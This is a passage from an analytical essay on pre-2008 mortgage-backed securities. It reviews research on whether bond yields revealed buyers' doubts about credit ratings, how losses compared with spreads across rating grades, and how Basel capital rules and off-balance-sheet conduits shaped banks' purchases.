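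A coupon could also predict trouble even if buyers made no judgement about risk. Riskier borrowers pay higher mortgage rates, and a bank can use some of the extra interest to raise a fixed-rate tranche's coupon, then sell the tranche above face value. Adelino, who had no issue prices, would record a high yield on such a bond even though its buyer earned an ordinary one. *Sponsor Risk and the Performance of Asset-backed Securities* (Faltin-Traeger, Johnson and Mayer, 2011) covers more than 110,000 asset-backed bonds and has issue prices for 37% of them. The median price was face value, and 95% of the prices were above 99.8% of face value. On a three-year bond, a 0.2% discount adds only about 7 basis points to the yield, so Adelino probably missed few large discounts, but these figures don't rule out sales above face value.

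### A test with prices instead of downgrades

Adelino judged outcomes by the rating agencies' own opinions, and the agencies may have been slow to admit mistakes. He, Qian and Strahan instead used market prices, measuring how far each tranche's price had moved between the first month after issue and April 2009, or the date of repayment if earlier. They had price histories for 9,299 tranches issued from 2000 to 2006, about 45% of which had repaid in full before the crisis.

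The study again focused mainly on issuer size, because buyers had demanded higher yields from large issuers during the boom. For tranches sold from 2004 to 2006, the median price fall by April 2009 was 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones. These medians combine all ratings and cover only tranches that were still outstanding, because price histories stop when a tranche is repaid. In regressions that control for rating, expected life and location, AAA tranches from an issuer with a 10% market share in 2006 fell about 10 percentage points more than those from a tiny issuer, and lower-rated tranches fell about 11 points more. When the regressions include a separate constant for each issuer, the result holds for lower-rated tranches but not for AAA ones.

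He and colleagues then added the yield at issue. If buyers had seen the trouble coming, tranches with higher yields should have fallen further. The regression includes the logarithm of the spread and its product with HOT, the measure of how busy the market was in each year. For AAA tranches in 2006, when HOT was 25%, the effect of the logarithm on the price change was

$$-0.0096-0.5516\times0.25\approx-0.148.$$

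A AAA tranche with a spread of 100 basis points lost about 10 percentage points more of its price than one with a spread of 50. For 2000, when HOT was 5%, the difference was less than 3 points. In this test, AAA yields therefore helped predict losses, mostly for bonds from the boom years. The result hardly changes when the model includes a separate constant for each issuer.

The result for lower-rated tranches is more surprising. The same sum for 2006 is 0.1241 − 0.5828 × 0.25, or about −0.022, so doubling the spread went with an extra fall of only 1.5 points. For 2000 the sum is positive, so higher-yielding tranches held their value better. He and colleagues emphasise that the interaction with the boom is significant in both groups, but the sizes of the effects imply that lower-rated yields predicted almost nothing. Adelino found the reverse, that yields were informative below AAA but not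 at AAA.

The yields buyers demanded only partly predicted the price falls. Among AAA tranches with yield data, those from an issuer with a 10% share in 2006 fell an extra 9.5 points before controlling for yield and 6.3 points after. Yields therefore accounted for about a third of the difference between large and small issuers at AAA, and about an eighth below AAA.

### Why the two studies disagree about AAA

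| | Adelino | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of issue | 2003–2007 | 2000–2006 |
| Outcome | Loss of at least one letter grade | Change in price |
| Last date | September 2008 | April 2009 |
| AAA tranches with yields | 11,802, the lowest-ranking in each pool | 3,065, from the larger deals |
| AAA yields | No link overall, but a link in the largest deals and, by September 2008, for 2005–2007 issues | Clear link, strongest for boom years |
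| Yields below AAA | Clear link in every grade | Almost no link in 2006 |

Deal size might explain the disagreement about AAA yields. He and colleagues took their prices from Bloomberg, which provided histories only for the larger deals, and Adelino found that AAA yields were informative only in the largest quarter of deals. If buyers examined the pools behind big AAA issues and ignored the small ones, the two studies could both be right about their own samples. Nobody has tested this by running Adelino's regression on only the tranches with Bloomberg prices. Deal size also doesn't explain the disagreement about yields below AAA, which Adelino found most informative in the largest deals, where He and colleagues found little information.

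The dates may explain both halves of the pattern. Yields can only predict differences in outcome, and in September 2008 the big differences were among the lower grades, while most AAA tranches still had their original rating. By April 2009 AAA prices had diverged, but many lower-rated tranches were close to worthless. In Adelino's data, about 78% of BBB ratings on 2006 issues had fallen to CCC or lower by late 2008, compared with 0.4% of AAA ratings. Once nearly all BBB bonds had collapsed, an extra 30 basis points of yield in 2006 could hardly distinguish among them. This is also a conjecture, though it fits Adelino's AAA estimates, which turned positive for the boom years at the last date he could observe.

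Prices can also fall without a default. In April 2009 a AAA tranche could sell far below face value because buyers had no cash or feared a forced sale, even if it would later repay in full. These price falls are larger for long-lived bonds, because the higher yield that buyers demand applies over more years. Doubling a AAA tranche's expected life was associated with an extra price fall of about 10 points in the regression without yields, and about 6.5 points in the regression with them. AAA yields therefore probably predicted, in part, price falls on long bonds that were hard to sell. Buyers could have priced that risk correctly without doubting the loans.

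Some AAA buyers, especially in large boom-year deals, most likely told better pools from worse ones, though less consistently than buyers of lower-rated tranches did. The argument that AAA yields held no information is weaker than Adelino's abstract suggests, but claims that they held a lot rely on prices that reflected more than credit losses.

### A longer record of asset-backed bonds

Faltin-Traeger and colleagues followed their bonds for longer than either of these studies did. Their sample ran from 1995 to 2008, with ratings up to the end of 2009. About five-sixths of the bonds were backed by home loans, and the rest included bonds backed by car loans, student loans and commercial mortgages. They estimated how long each bond kept its original S&P rating and found that higher spreads at issue predicted an earlier downgrade, which supports Adelino's general result. They estimated a single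 effect of the spread for all grades, so their test can't show whether AAA buyers were different. They also had to guess the expected life of about four-fifths of the bonds from the average for similar ones.

Faltin-Traeger and colleagues found that yields reflected little of the sponsor's financial strength, which predicted how long its bonds kept their ratings. Bonds sponsored by American non-banks lost their ratings 15% sooner than those sponsored by American banks, and those sponsored by foreign non-banks 23% sooner. If buyers had taken this into account, adding the yield to the model should have weakened the sponsor's effect, but the effect barely changed. The researchers infer that neither the rating agencies nor the buyers fully appreciated how much the sponsor mattered.

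Their estimates also suggest that buyers of AAA bonds did not fully use public information. The sponsor's credit rating and capital predicted downgrades more strongly for AAA bonds than for the others. The sponsor's executives may have known even more. In the boom and afterwards, bonds lost their ratings about 10% sooner if these executives had sold more of the sponsor's shares than they bought in the three months before the issue.

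Buyers probably didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. Demiroglu and James found lower yields on deals whose sponsor had made the loans. In He and colleagues' regressions with issuer fixed effects, AAA spreads rose by about 7% when the issuer's own credit rating fell by a full letter. Buyers evidently demanded somewhat higher yields from weak issuers, but not enough to account for how badly their bonds performed.

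### Tranches with one rating and tranches with several

The most recent of these tests, *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016), compared yields with actual losses and separated tranches by how many ratings they had. Below AAA, tranches with a single rating lost more than those with several. Yields predicted losses on the single-rated tranches but not on the others, while ratings explained less about the single-rated ones.

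Ratings shopping would produce this pattern. Buyers who suspect that a bank has published only its most favourable rating have to examine the loans themselves, so the yields they demand contain information that the rating lacks. When a tranche has two or three published ratings, the ratings are more trustworthy and yields add less information.

The absence of a link between yields and losses therefore needn't mean that buyers were ignorant. If the ratings of multi-rated tranches contained nearly all the available information, careful buyers would have had little else to price. The finding still limits Adelino's result. Adelino found informative yields in every grade below AAA, but about 78% of the tranches in that sample had more than one rating. If He and colleagues are right, the minority with one rating may have supplied much of that information. The studies use different outcomes, losses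 and downgrades, so they may not conflict directly.

By contrast, about 93% of AAA tranches had two or three AAA ratings, and the agencies agreed 97% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the agencies were catering to investors who could buy a tranche only if it had several AAA ratings. Withholding a AAA rating would have made the tranche unsaleable to those investors, so each agency had a strong reason to go along with the others.

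But near-unanimous ratings could also come from honest agencies. A bank that needs two AAA ratings can thicken the loss-absorbing cushion until the stricter agency is satisfied. The published ratings will then agree without anyone having lowered a standard, so the agreement rate can't show whether agencies lowered theirs. Either way, buyers of AAA bonds had lost a useful signal. Investors could demand higher yields on lower-rated tranches with a missing or conflicting rating, but nearly every AAA tranche had two or three matching ratings.

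### Whether buyers gave the letter too much weight

Adelino held the rating fixed and looked for information in the yield. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (2011), Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead held fixed many facts about the loans and the bond, and studied the part of the rating that those facts didn't explain. For example, two tranches might have similar borrowers and similar cushions, but one is rated A and the other BBB. If the agencies had seen something real that wasn't in the data, the BBB tranche should default more often, and buyers would be right to pay less for it.

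Prices closely followed this unexplained part of the rating, but that part had much less power to predict default. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that prices were too sensitive to ratings, given how much information the ratings contained. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it covers only subprime bonds.

The finding is compatible with Adelino's. A buyer could rightly charge 20 basis points extra for a pool from a careless lender and also charge 80 extra for a lower rating that justified only 30. Yields would then predict failure among bonds with the same rating, as Adelino found, but still depend too much on the rating. On this evidence, many buyers started from the rating and adjusted for other information, but not by enough.

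## Was the discount large enough for the risk?

Buyers could have doubted the right bonds and still charged too little for them. To see how much loss a yield premium pays for, multiply it by the average time over which the buyer collects it:

$$L^{*}=s\times T.$$

Here *s* is the extra yield per year, *T* is the weighted average life, and *L\** is the share of principal that the buyer could lose and still break even. He et al. estimated that a large issuer's AAA tranches paid 19 basis points more than a small issuer's in 2006. Over the mean expected life of 5.6 years, that adds up to 106 basis points, enough to cover a loss of about 1.1% of principal.

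The formula still works when homeowners repay gradually. If half the principal comes back after one year and half after five, the buyer earns 19 basis points a year on all of it for one year and on half of it for four more. The total is 57 basis points, which is 19 times the average life of three years. Interest on the premium makes little difference. A buyer who reinvests the premium at 5% and loses principal only at the end could absorb a loss of 1.2%. Early losses are worse, because a tranche pays no interest on principal it has already lost.

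For AAA tranches, 19 basis points is probably too high. The more likely range of 6 to 13 basis points would have covered a loss of only 0.3% to 0.7%.

A premium for one group of deals over another has to cover only the difference in their losses. In Demiroglu and James's Alt-A figures, deals with none of the sponsor's own loans yielded 10 basis points more, enough to cover 0.56 percentage points of extra losses over 5.6 years. By August 2009 those deals had lost 0.76 percentage points more than the others, after allowing for differences in borrowers and the fall in house prices. The premium was therefore about three-quarters of what buyers needed up to then. The shortfall probably grew afterwards, because the crash was not over.

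### Losses up to 2013

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, collected data on monthly payments and losses for nearly all American MBS without a guarantee. By December 2013, AAA bonds issued up to 2008 had lost $95 billion of their original $4.4 trillion, or 2.2% (2.3% in the abstract). Losses on every lower grade were far larger.

The table compares these losses with those that yields could have covered. The AAA spread is Adelino's average spread over Treasuries, and the spreads for the lower grades are the AAA spread plus his adjusted gaps of 17, 47 and 130 basis points.

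| Rating at issue | Spread, basis points | Loss it could cover over 5.6 years | Actual loss, all issues up to 2008 | Issues of 2003–2005 | Issues of 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 122 | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| AA | 139 | 7.8% | 33% | 12% | 56% |
| A | 169 | 9.5% | 39% | 20% | 71% |
| BBB | 252 | 14% | 47% | 32% | 71% |

The AAA spread appears to have covered three times the average loss, but some of it paid for things other than credit losses. About 50 of the 122 basis points were the difference between LIBOR and Treasury yields, and about 20 were the cost of early repayment, as estimated in the earlier example. The remaining 52 would have covered a loss of 2.9%, still more than the average. In 2006, the AAA spread was probably nearer 100 basis points. Subtracting the same 70 leaves 30, which would have covered a loss of 1.7%, about a third of what AAA tranches from 2006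 to 2008 lost.

The spreads on lower grades were too small to cover the losses, even with nothing subtracted from them. A buyer who chose AA over AAA earned 17 basis points more a year, worth about 1% over the bond's life, and lost 31 percentage points more of the principal. The calculation also makes BBB tranches look better than they were, because a tranche that loses all its principal after three years has paid only about 7.5% in extra yield, about half the 14% in the table.

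Ospina and Uhlig also calculated the return to an investor who bought at face value and held on to the bonds. AAA bonds returned 2.4% to 3.3% a year on average, depending on whether the principal outstanding in 2013 was worth 80%, 90% or 100% of its face value. They compared this with ten-year Treasury yields of 3% to 4% in 2008, although most of the bonds were sold in earlier years, when investors had different alternatives. Fixed-rate AAA bonds returned 3.6% to 4.8%, and floating-rate ones 0.4% to 3.8%. The fall in interest rates after 2007 explains much of that gap, so these returns are a poor measure of whether buyers had charged enough for the risk of default.

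Ospina and Uhlig write that AAA bonds "did ok", by which they mean compared with the popular account of the crisis. Moody's tables set the expected loss on a AAA bond at 0.0055% over ten years, and the actual loss was about 400 times that. Ospina and Uhlig accept that a loss of this size after six years would suit a BBB bond. They expect the final loss to be only slightly higher, because lower-rated bonds still provided $341 billion of cushion. This is not very reassuring, because the cushion in one deal can't protect the holders of another. The $341 billion is also close to the original value of all the lower-rated bonds minus their losses, so it probably includes bonds that had already been repaid.

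### Why subprime AAA tranches did best

AAA tranches lost 2.2% on average, but losses varied widely by type of loan. AAA tranches of subprime deals lost 0.4%, those of prime deals 1.3%, and those of Alt-A deals 6.5%. For bonds from 2006 to 2008, the subprime loss was still only 0.7%, while the Alt-A loss was 9.5%.

The thickness of the cushions explains most of this. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, examined 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007. On average, 82.4% of a subprime deal and 93.1% of an Alt-A deal was rated AAA, which left cushions of 17.6% and 6.9% beneath the AAA bonds. Ospina and Uhlig found similar losses for the two types across all ratings, at 10.0% for subprime and 10.9% for Alt-A. A loss of about 10% uses up little more than half the average subprime cushion and all of the Alt-A one. The agencies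 had expected Alt-A borrowers to default much less often than they did.

Buyers of subprime AAA tranches therefore seem to have charged enough. Ospina and Uhlig (2016), an earlier draft with the same title, describes the ABX indexes, which let traders buy and sell insurance on 20 subprime deals at a time. Sellers of insurance on the AAA index for deals from the second half of 2005 received a fixed 18 basis points a year. That comes to 0.9% over five years, the minimum expected life of the index's AAA tranches. Subprime AAA tranches issued from 2003 to 2005 lost 0.1%. The comparison slightly overstates how well the premium covered losses, because the index left out the shortest AAA tranches, which were the safest.

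Alt-A buyers accepted spreads far too low for the losses that followed. Covering a 9.5% loss over 5.6 years takes 170 basis points a year, which is more than the average AAA spread.

### Why prices fell further than the losses

In He and colleagues' price data, AAA tranches from a large issuer had fallen about 10 points more than those from a tiny issuer by April 2009. A premium worth 1.1% looks negligible next to that gap.

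A shortage of cash among buyers can by itself explain a large fall in a bond's price. Suppose a bond with six years left pays 5% a year, and buyers now want 15%. They will pay only about $62 for each $100 of face value. If the homeowners then keep paying their mortgages, a holder who never sells gets the full $100 and all the interest.

Fear of default contributed too, and some of it turned out to be exaggerated. According to Ospina and Uhlig, Stanton and Wallace (2011) found that crisis prices for the AAA indexes were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults. In the 2016 draft, the worst-hit AAA index lost up to 6% a month between June 2007 and May 2009, which compounds to about three-quarters of its value. The AAA indexes then recovered strongly, unlike nearly all the lower-rated ones, but an investor who held the worst AAA index from June 2007 to the end of 2013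 still lost 0.41% a month. The draft calls this modest, but it compounds to about 27% over six and a half years.

Cash losses are a better measure than prices of whether a discount made up for defaults, because the buyer collects the extra yield over the life of the bond and ends up with whatever principal is repaid. Prices matter more to a fund that has borrowed to buy and may have to sell when they are lowest. The liquidity premium compensates for that danger, and a fund that didn't demand one made a mistake even if the rating was perfect.

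Neither yardstick shows what a buyer should have expected in 2006, because the crash was only one possible outcome. The 30 basis points left over for AAA default risk would have covered a loss of 1.7%. If the only possibilities were no loss and a 4.8% loss in a crash, that was enough as long as the chance of a crash was below about 35%. Losses in a slump hurt investors more, and if they are weighted at 2.8 times their probability, as in the earlier example, the limit falls to about 12%. A careful buyer could have put the chance of a national housing crash below that, in which case the AAA yield was adequate on average.

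The same calculation looks much worse for AA buyers. Their extra 1% covered the extra loss of 31 points only if the chance of the crash was below 3%, or about 1% at the slump price. The shortfall was largest just below the AAA line, where buyers accepted much larger losses for slightly more yield.

### AAA tranches of CDOs

Ospina and Uhlig's figures leave out CDOs, which passed losses on mortgage bonds to a second set of holders. This avoids counting the same losses twice, but it also omits the AAA buyers who did worst.

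In the New Century deal described earlier, a pool loss of 6% would wipe out the plain BBB tranche and cost the AAA holders nothing. Suppose a CDO has bought the BBB tranches of a hundred such deals and sold AAA bonds against them with a 20% cushion. If a moderately bad housing market makes every pool lose 6%, all hundred tranches are worthless and the CDO's AAA holders lose all their money, even though their bonds have the same rating as the mortgage deals' AAA bonds, which lose nothing.

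Real CDOs held a mixture of AAA and lower-rated bonds. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2011) studied 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. About 30% of the underlying bonds by value were rated AAA, but over 80% of the bonds the CDOs issued were. If the AAA part of such a pool lost nothing and the rest lost 60%, which is within the range for AA to BBB bonds from 2006 to 2008, the pool would lose 42%. The lower tranches would absorb the first 20 points, and the other 22 would fall on AAA tranches that make up 80% of the deal, so their holders would lose about 28%. The European AAA CDO tranches that paid 45 basis points over LIBOR would have earned 3.2% above LIBOR in seven years, about a ninth of that loss.

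The 28% is a rough estimate, and it is probably too low for many CDOs because the bonds inside them were worse than average. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that the agencies downgraded these bonds at least twice as severely as bonds with the same initial rating that were not in CDOs. Even after they controlled for many visible features, including the yield at issue, the downgrades were 50% to 100% more severe, so the yields on the underlying bonds had reflected only part of the extra risk.

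CDO sponsors could save money by choosing bad bonds, because an agency rating a CDO judged each underlying bond by its letter rating alone. An AA bond selling at 95% of face value counted the same as one selling at full face value. Buyers of the CDO's AAA tranches could have worked out this incentive, but Faltin-Traeger and Mayer think they could not have judged from the bonds' visible features how bad the selection was. Bonds that went into both ordinary CDOs and synthetic ones, which sold insurance on bonds without owning them, had an average of 2.5 published ratings, compared with 2.1 for bonds outside CDOs. A buyer who found extra ratings reassuring would have been misled.

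### Spreads while standards slipped

If buyers had been watching the agencies closely, the discount should have grown as the ratings became less reliable. Ashcraft and colleagues measured that decline for mortgage deals. For each half-year, they estimated a mortgage-default model using only data available beforehand and used it to predict defaults in each new deal. They then asked how much subordination the agencies required for a given level of predicted risk and other protection.

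Adjusted for the risk of the loans, the required cushion rose from 2001 to 2004 and fell significantly from the start of 2005 to mid-2007. An earlier version of the study, which Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite, put the fall at about 20% from mid-2005 to mid-2007. The decline was easy to miss because raw cushions barely changed from 2005 to mid-2007, while borrowers became much riskier. Moody's told the Senate in 2007 that it had raised cushions on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Even if that is true, the increase may have been too small for the risk of the loans.

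Over the same years spreads fell, whereas growing doubt about the ratings would have raised them. Adelino's average spread dropped by 78 basis points between 2003 and 2006. Part of the drop may reflect a shift toward floating-rate tranches, which were nearly 90% of subprime bonds in Ospina and Uhlig's data but only about 46% of prime ones. With the invented spreads used earlier, 70 basis points for AAA floaters and 155 for fixed-rate tranches, a rise in the floaters' share from 40% to 60% would lower the average by 17 points even if the spread on each bond stayed the same.

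Corporate spreads were falling too. The AAA corporate spread fell by about 45 basis points over 2005 and 2006, while Adelino's average fell by 15 between those two years. The mortgage premium may therefore have widened slightly relative to corporate spreads, though a yearly average over all grades is poorly suited to detecting a change of a few basis points. The premium that He and colleagues found for large issuers also appeared mainly in the boom years. Discounts on some bonds therefore grew while the general level of yields fell.

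The discount grew too little to match the decline in rating standards. In regressions by He and colleagues, AAA spreads were 7% higher when the cushion was thinner by 10% of the deal. Cutting the average subprime cushion by 20% thins it by 3.5% of the deal, so at that rate buyers would have wanted about 2.5% more spread. On a spread of 100 basis points, that is 2 or 3 basis points, enough to cover a loss of 0.14%.

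### The view that everyone misjudged house prices

The agencies have a defence that would also explain the small discount. Devan Sharma, the president of S&P, wrote in 2009 that virtually no one in the market had expected house prices to fall so steeply. If buyers made the same forecast as the agencies, they had no reason to distrust the ratings, and low yields would reflect a shared mistake about housing.

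Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, tested whether analysts could have seen the losses coming. They split the growth of foreclosures *f* over time into two parts:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{df}{dp}\times\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

A foreclosure forecast depends on how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices and on how prices move. When default models of the kind the industry used were estimated only on data up to 2004 and then given the actual path of prices, they predicted a large rise in foreclosures, though smaller than the one that happened. The models fell short partly because the industry's data tracked loans rather than homeowners, so a family that refinanced twice before losing its house appeared as two repaid loans and one foreclosure.

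Analysts' reports show that they understood how much falling house prices would increase losses. In August 2005, an investment bank estimated that a typical subprime deal would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5%. When Gerardi and colleagues were writing, market prices implied a loss of 18.3% for such a deal. But the bank gave this "meltdown" scenario a probability of only 5%, and gave 50% to a scenario in which prices rose by 5%. A Bet On It blog post, *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, quotes a paper that discusses what seems to be the same report and attributes it to Lehman Brothers. The paper describes the 5% fall as an annual rate in the near term, and includes a "pessimistic" case with flat prices and losses of 11.1%.

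These scenarios fit the yields quite well. A subprime AAA tranche with a 20% cushion survives even the meltdown, so an analyst who took that report seriously had no reason to discount its rating. The BBB tranche of the New Century deal would be worthless in the meltdown. It would also be worthless in the pessimistic case unless the deal's surplus interest absorbed more than half the loss. But at a 5% probability, the meltdown adds only 5 points to the tranche's expected loss, and a BBB spread could cover about 14 points. For AA tranches, a 5% chance of an extra 31-point loss justifies a spread of about 28 basis points a year, before any allowance for slumps. Buyers received 17, which is too little but much closer to what the bank's forecast justified than to what the actual losses would have justified.

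The report is weaker evidence about buyers than about analysts, because investment banks sold these bonds and their analysts had little to gain from giving a crash a high probability. Such incentives are less likely to explain what people in the business did with their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses public records to trace the home purchases of mid-level managers who attended the industry's largest conference in 2006 and worked at firms that issued or invested in securitised debt. It compares them with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not practise property law.

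The securitisation managers neither sold their houses before the crash nor avoided buying others, as managers who expected it could have done. Between 2004 and 2006 they increased their exposure to housing, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups, and the managers who worked for sellers of the bonds did especially badly. High bonuses don't easily explain this, because the stock analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years as well.

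The study rules out a widespread belief among these managers that a national crash was near. It is weaker evidence about their views on subprime loans, because the managers were not subprime borrowers, and someone could expect defaults in poor neighbourhoods while feeling confident about a house in Los Angeles. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether any of the managers had hedged, for example by betting against homebuilders' shares.

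Rating agencies and investors could have corrected some errors in the ratings without forecasting a fall in house prices. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with visibly risky loans, especially those with many borrowers whose incomes were undocumented, did worse than their ratings implied in every year from 2001 to 2007, including years that the crash hardly touched. Some of this underperformance was already visible in data published before the crisis.

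Shared optimism about housing also can't explain why buyers charged large issuers more than small ones for the same rating, but it does help explain why the difference was so small. While house prices rise, a borrower who should never have been given a loan can refinance or sell, so a careless lender's deal loses almost as little as a careful one's. A buyer who suspected the lender but saw only a one-in-twenty chance of a national fall in prices would have asked for just a few extra basis points, because the large loss seemed unlikely.

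## Why did investors who doubted the ratings still buy?

An investor can doubt a rating and still benefit from it. Suppose a bank's treasurer concludes that a AAA tranche is no safer than an AA bond. The treasurer will offer less for it, but the bank's regulator will still count it as AAA, and so will many of the funds that might buy it later. If the lower price makes up for the extra risk, the treasurer should buy. Rules based on ratings made such purchases more attractive because the benefit to the bank depended only on the rating.

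### What a AAA rating saved a bank

Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. The international Basel rules required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. An asset's risk weight is the fraction of its value that counts in this total. Adelino notes that from 2002 American regulators gave AAA and AA mortgage tranches a weight of 20%, the same as bonds issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Ordinary company debt had a weight of 100%, whatever its rating.

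A bank that bought $100 of a AAA tranche therefore needed $100 × 20% × 8%, or $1.60, of capital and could borrow the other $98.40. Suppose the tranche paid 15 basis points more than others with the same rating because buyers had doubts about its issuer. The extra 15 cents a year went to shareholders who had put up $1.60, so it added 9.4 percentage points to their return, as long as the bond suffered no losses. On $100 of company debt, which needed $8 of capital, the same 15 cents would have added only 1.9 points. In general, an extra spread *s* on an asset with risk weight *w* adds this much to the return on capital:

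$$\frac{s}{0.08\,w}$$

The table adds two cases from Efing (2016), *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*. The first is an ordinary AAA securitised bond under the later Basel II rules, which set a 12% risk weight for it at banks that rated their own loans. The second is a bond that a bank held through a conduit, an off-balance-sheet company.

| Where the $100 went | Capital needed | Added to the return on capital by 15 basis points |
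|---|---|---|
| Company debt, 100% weight | $8.00 | 1.9 points |
| AAA tranche, 20% weight | $1.60 | 9.4 points |
| AAA tranche, 12% weight | $0.96 | 16 points |
| AAA tranche in a conduit, a tenth of the 20%-weight charge | $0.16 | 94 points |

The discount could be a reason to buy, because a bank that could hold only a fixed amount of risk-weighted assets earned the most by filling that allowance with the highest-yielding bonds in each category. Economists call this reaching for yield.

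A low risk weight was also valuable in itself. If shareholders want a 15% return and lenders want 5%, replacing $6.40 of capital with borrowing for each $100 invested saves a bank 64 cents a year. On those assumptions, a bank would do equally well buying a AAA tranche that paid 64 basis points less than company debt after expected losses. A treasurer who thought a tranche should pay 30 basis points more than it did could still have good reason to buy it. The true saving is probably smaller, because shareholders in a bank that borrows more bear more risk and should want a higher return.

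If every buyer had valued the risk weight this highly, competition among them would have pushed yields on AAA mortgage tranches below those on AAA corporate bonds. Instead, the tranches yielded perhaps 10 to 30 basis points more in 2006. Banks with scarce capital therefore can't have set the price alone, and issuers must also have needed to attract investors who gained nothing from the risk weight.

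### Moving the bonds off the balance sheet

Conduits reduced the required capital further. A bank would set up a conduit to buy long-term bonds with money raised from commercial paper, which is debt that typically lasts a year or less. The bank usually promised to lend to the conduit if investors stopped renewing the paper, so if the bonds went bad, those investors could take their money out and the bank would have to pay.

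After the energy company Enron collapsed, a new rule forced companies to bring most securitised assets back onto their balance sheets. The July 2004 exemption freed banks and thrifts from that rule. According to He and colleagues, conduits then reduced the capital requirement to zero while leaving all the risk with the banks, whereas Efing puts the requirement at a tenth of what it would be for the same assets on the balance sheet. Either way, a bank could hold a very large amount of AAA bonds with almost no capital.

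The amount of commercial paper backed by such assets rose from about $600 billion in July 2004 to $1.2 trillion in the summer of 2007. The housing boom would have increased the supply of bonds even without the exemption, and not all conduits bought mortgage bonds, so the exemption can't explain the whole increase. But the conduits set up to earn the gap between long-term yields and short-term funding costs bought AAA bonds almost exclusively. According to Moody's figures that Adelino cites, American banks' conduits held about 94% of their assets in AAA securities. European banks' conduits had 19% of their assets in American MBS, of which 98% were AAA. Two German banks, Landesbank Sachsen and IKB, got into serious trouble through their conduits.

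### Which bonds banks chose when capital was short

Efing borrows a standard model to show how the rules change a bank's choices even if it understands every bond perfectly. The bank chooses its holdings *x* to solve

$$\max_x\ \mu'x-\frac{\gamma}{2}x'\Sigma x \quad\text{subject to}\quad w'x\le\kappa,$$

where *μ* is the list of expected returns, Σ describes how the returns vary together, *γ* is the bank's dislike of risk, *w* is the list of risk weights and *κ* is the most risk-weighted assets its capital allows. The solution is

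$$x=\frac{1}{\gamma}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\lambda w).$$

*λ* is the value to the bank of being allowed one more dollar of risk-weighted assets. If the bank has capital to spare, *λ* is zero and the weights don't matter.

Suppose two AAA tranches are equally risky and independent of each other, with expected returns of 30 and 45 basis points above the bank's borrowing cost. An unconstrained bank buys one and a half times as much of the second as of the first. If *λ* is 100 basis points and both risk weights are 20%, the bank subtracts 20 from each return, leaving 10 and 25, and buys two and a half times as much of the second. If *λ* is 150, it subtracts 30 and buys only the second. A shortage of capital makes the bank buy less in total but spend a larger share on the bonds with the highest yields.

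Efing tested this prediction with the German central bank's records of which bonds each bank in the country owned. For 58 banks and 1,884 securitised bonds issued between 2007 and 2012, he checked whether each bank had bought each bond within six months of issue. Among bonds with the same risk weight, an extra percentage point of spread raised the probability of purchase by about a third. It almost doubled the probability for banks near the minimum capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, and had no significant effect for banks with capital above about 16%.

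Banks with little capital might gamble whatever the rules. To check this, Efing replaced the regulatory ratio with capital as a share of total unweighted assets, which better measures how much shareholders had to lose and was only weakly related to the regulatory ratio. Banks with little capital by this measure did not reach for yield significantly more than others. This is good evidence that the rules mattered, although the average chance that a given bank bought a given bond was only 0.279%, which implies that the whole analysis rests on about 285 purchases.

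Efing's estimate of how much the banks gained is less certain. In his model, a bank with a capital ratio of 9% buys bonds that promise roughly four times the return on capital of those bought by a bank with a ratio of 20%. The difference is much smaller in a simple comparison of actual purchases, where the promised return on capital was 74% a year for banks with ratios of 10% or less and 47% for the rest. The constrained banks' bonds needed less capital per euro in the model but more in the simple comparison. Both methods show that these banks bought higher-yielding bonds. Among AAA bonds alone, theirs paid an average of 22 basis points more.

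Efing also looked for overrated bonds, defined as those that paid more than the average bond in the next category down. Banks were more likely to buy these, especially if they were short of capital, and he infers that they knew what they were buying. But a bond can pay that much and still deserve its rating if its losses would come in a slump or it would be hard to sell. His evidence from the loans is more convincing. Nine months after issue, the loan pools behind bonds bought by banks short of capital had more borrowers at least 90 days late than the pools behind other bonds with the same risk weight, and thicker cushions against losses or bond insurance did not make up for the difference.

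Efing's study shows that doubtful ratings didn't deter banks that needed them, but it is little evidence of how many buyers had doubts in 2005. Its bonds date from 2007 onwards, when many investors had begun to doubt ratings, and American loans backed only 4% of the securitised bonds on German banks' own balance sheets at the end of 2008. The published version, *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (2020), reports no evidence that differences in sophistication explain why banks reached for yield as their capital ran short.

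### American banks and their own bonds

The evidence on American banks gives more support to the view that they trusted the ratings. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much Across Banks?* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) estimates how much each bank held before the crisis. The typical bank held very little, but some large banks held more than their Tier 1 capital, the main measure of a bank's ability to absorb losses. Efing cites the paper's figures for banks with large trading operations, where highly rated tranches came to 5% of total assets on the balance sheet and another 1.6% off it. According to Erel and colleagues' slides on the same research, Citibank wrote down $17 billion of highly rated tranches in the last quarter of 2007.

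Banks that securitised more loans also held more highly rated tranches. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), considers two explanations: the banks may have been exploiting the capital rules, or they may have kept some of their own bonds to convince other investors that the bonds were good. Erel and colleagues favour the second.

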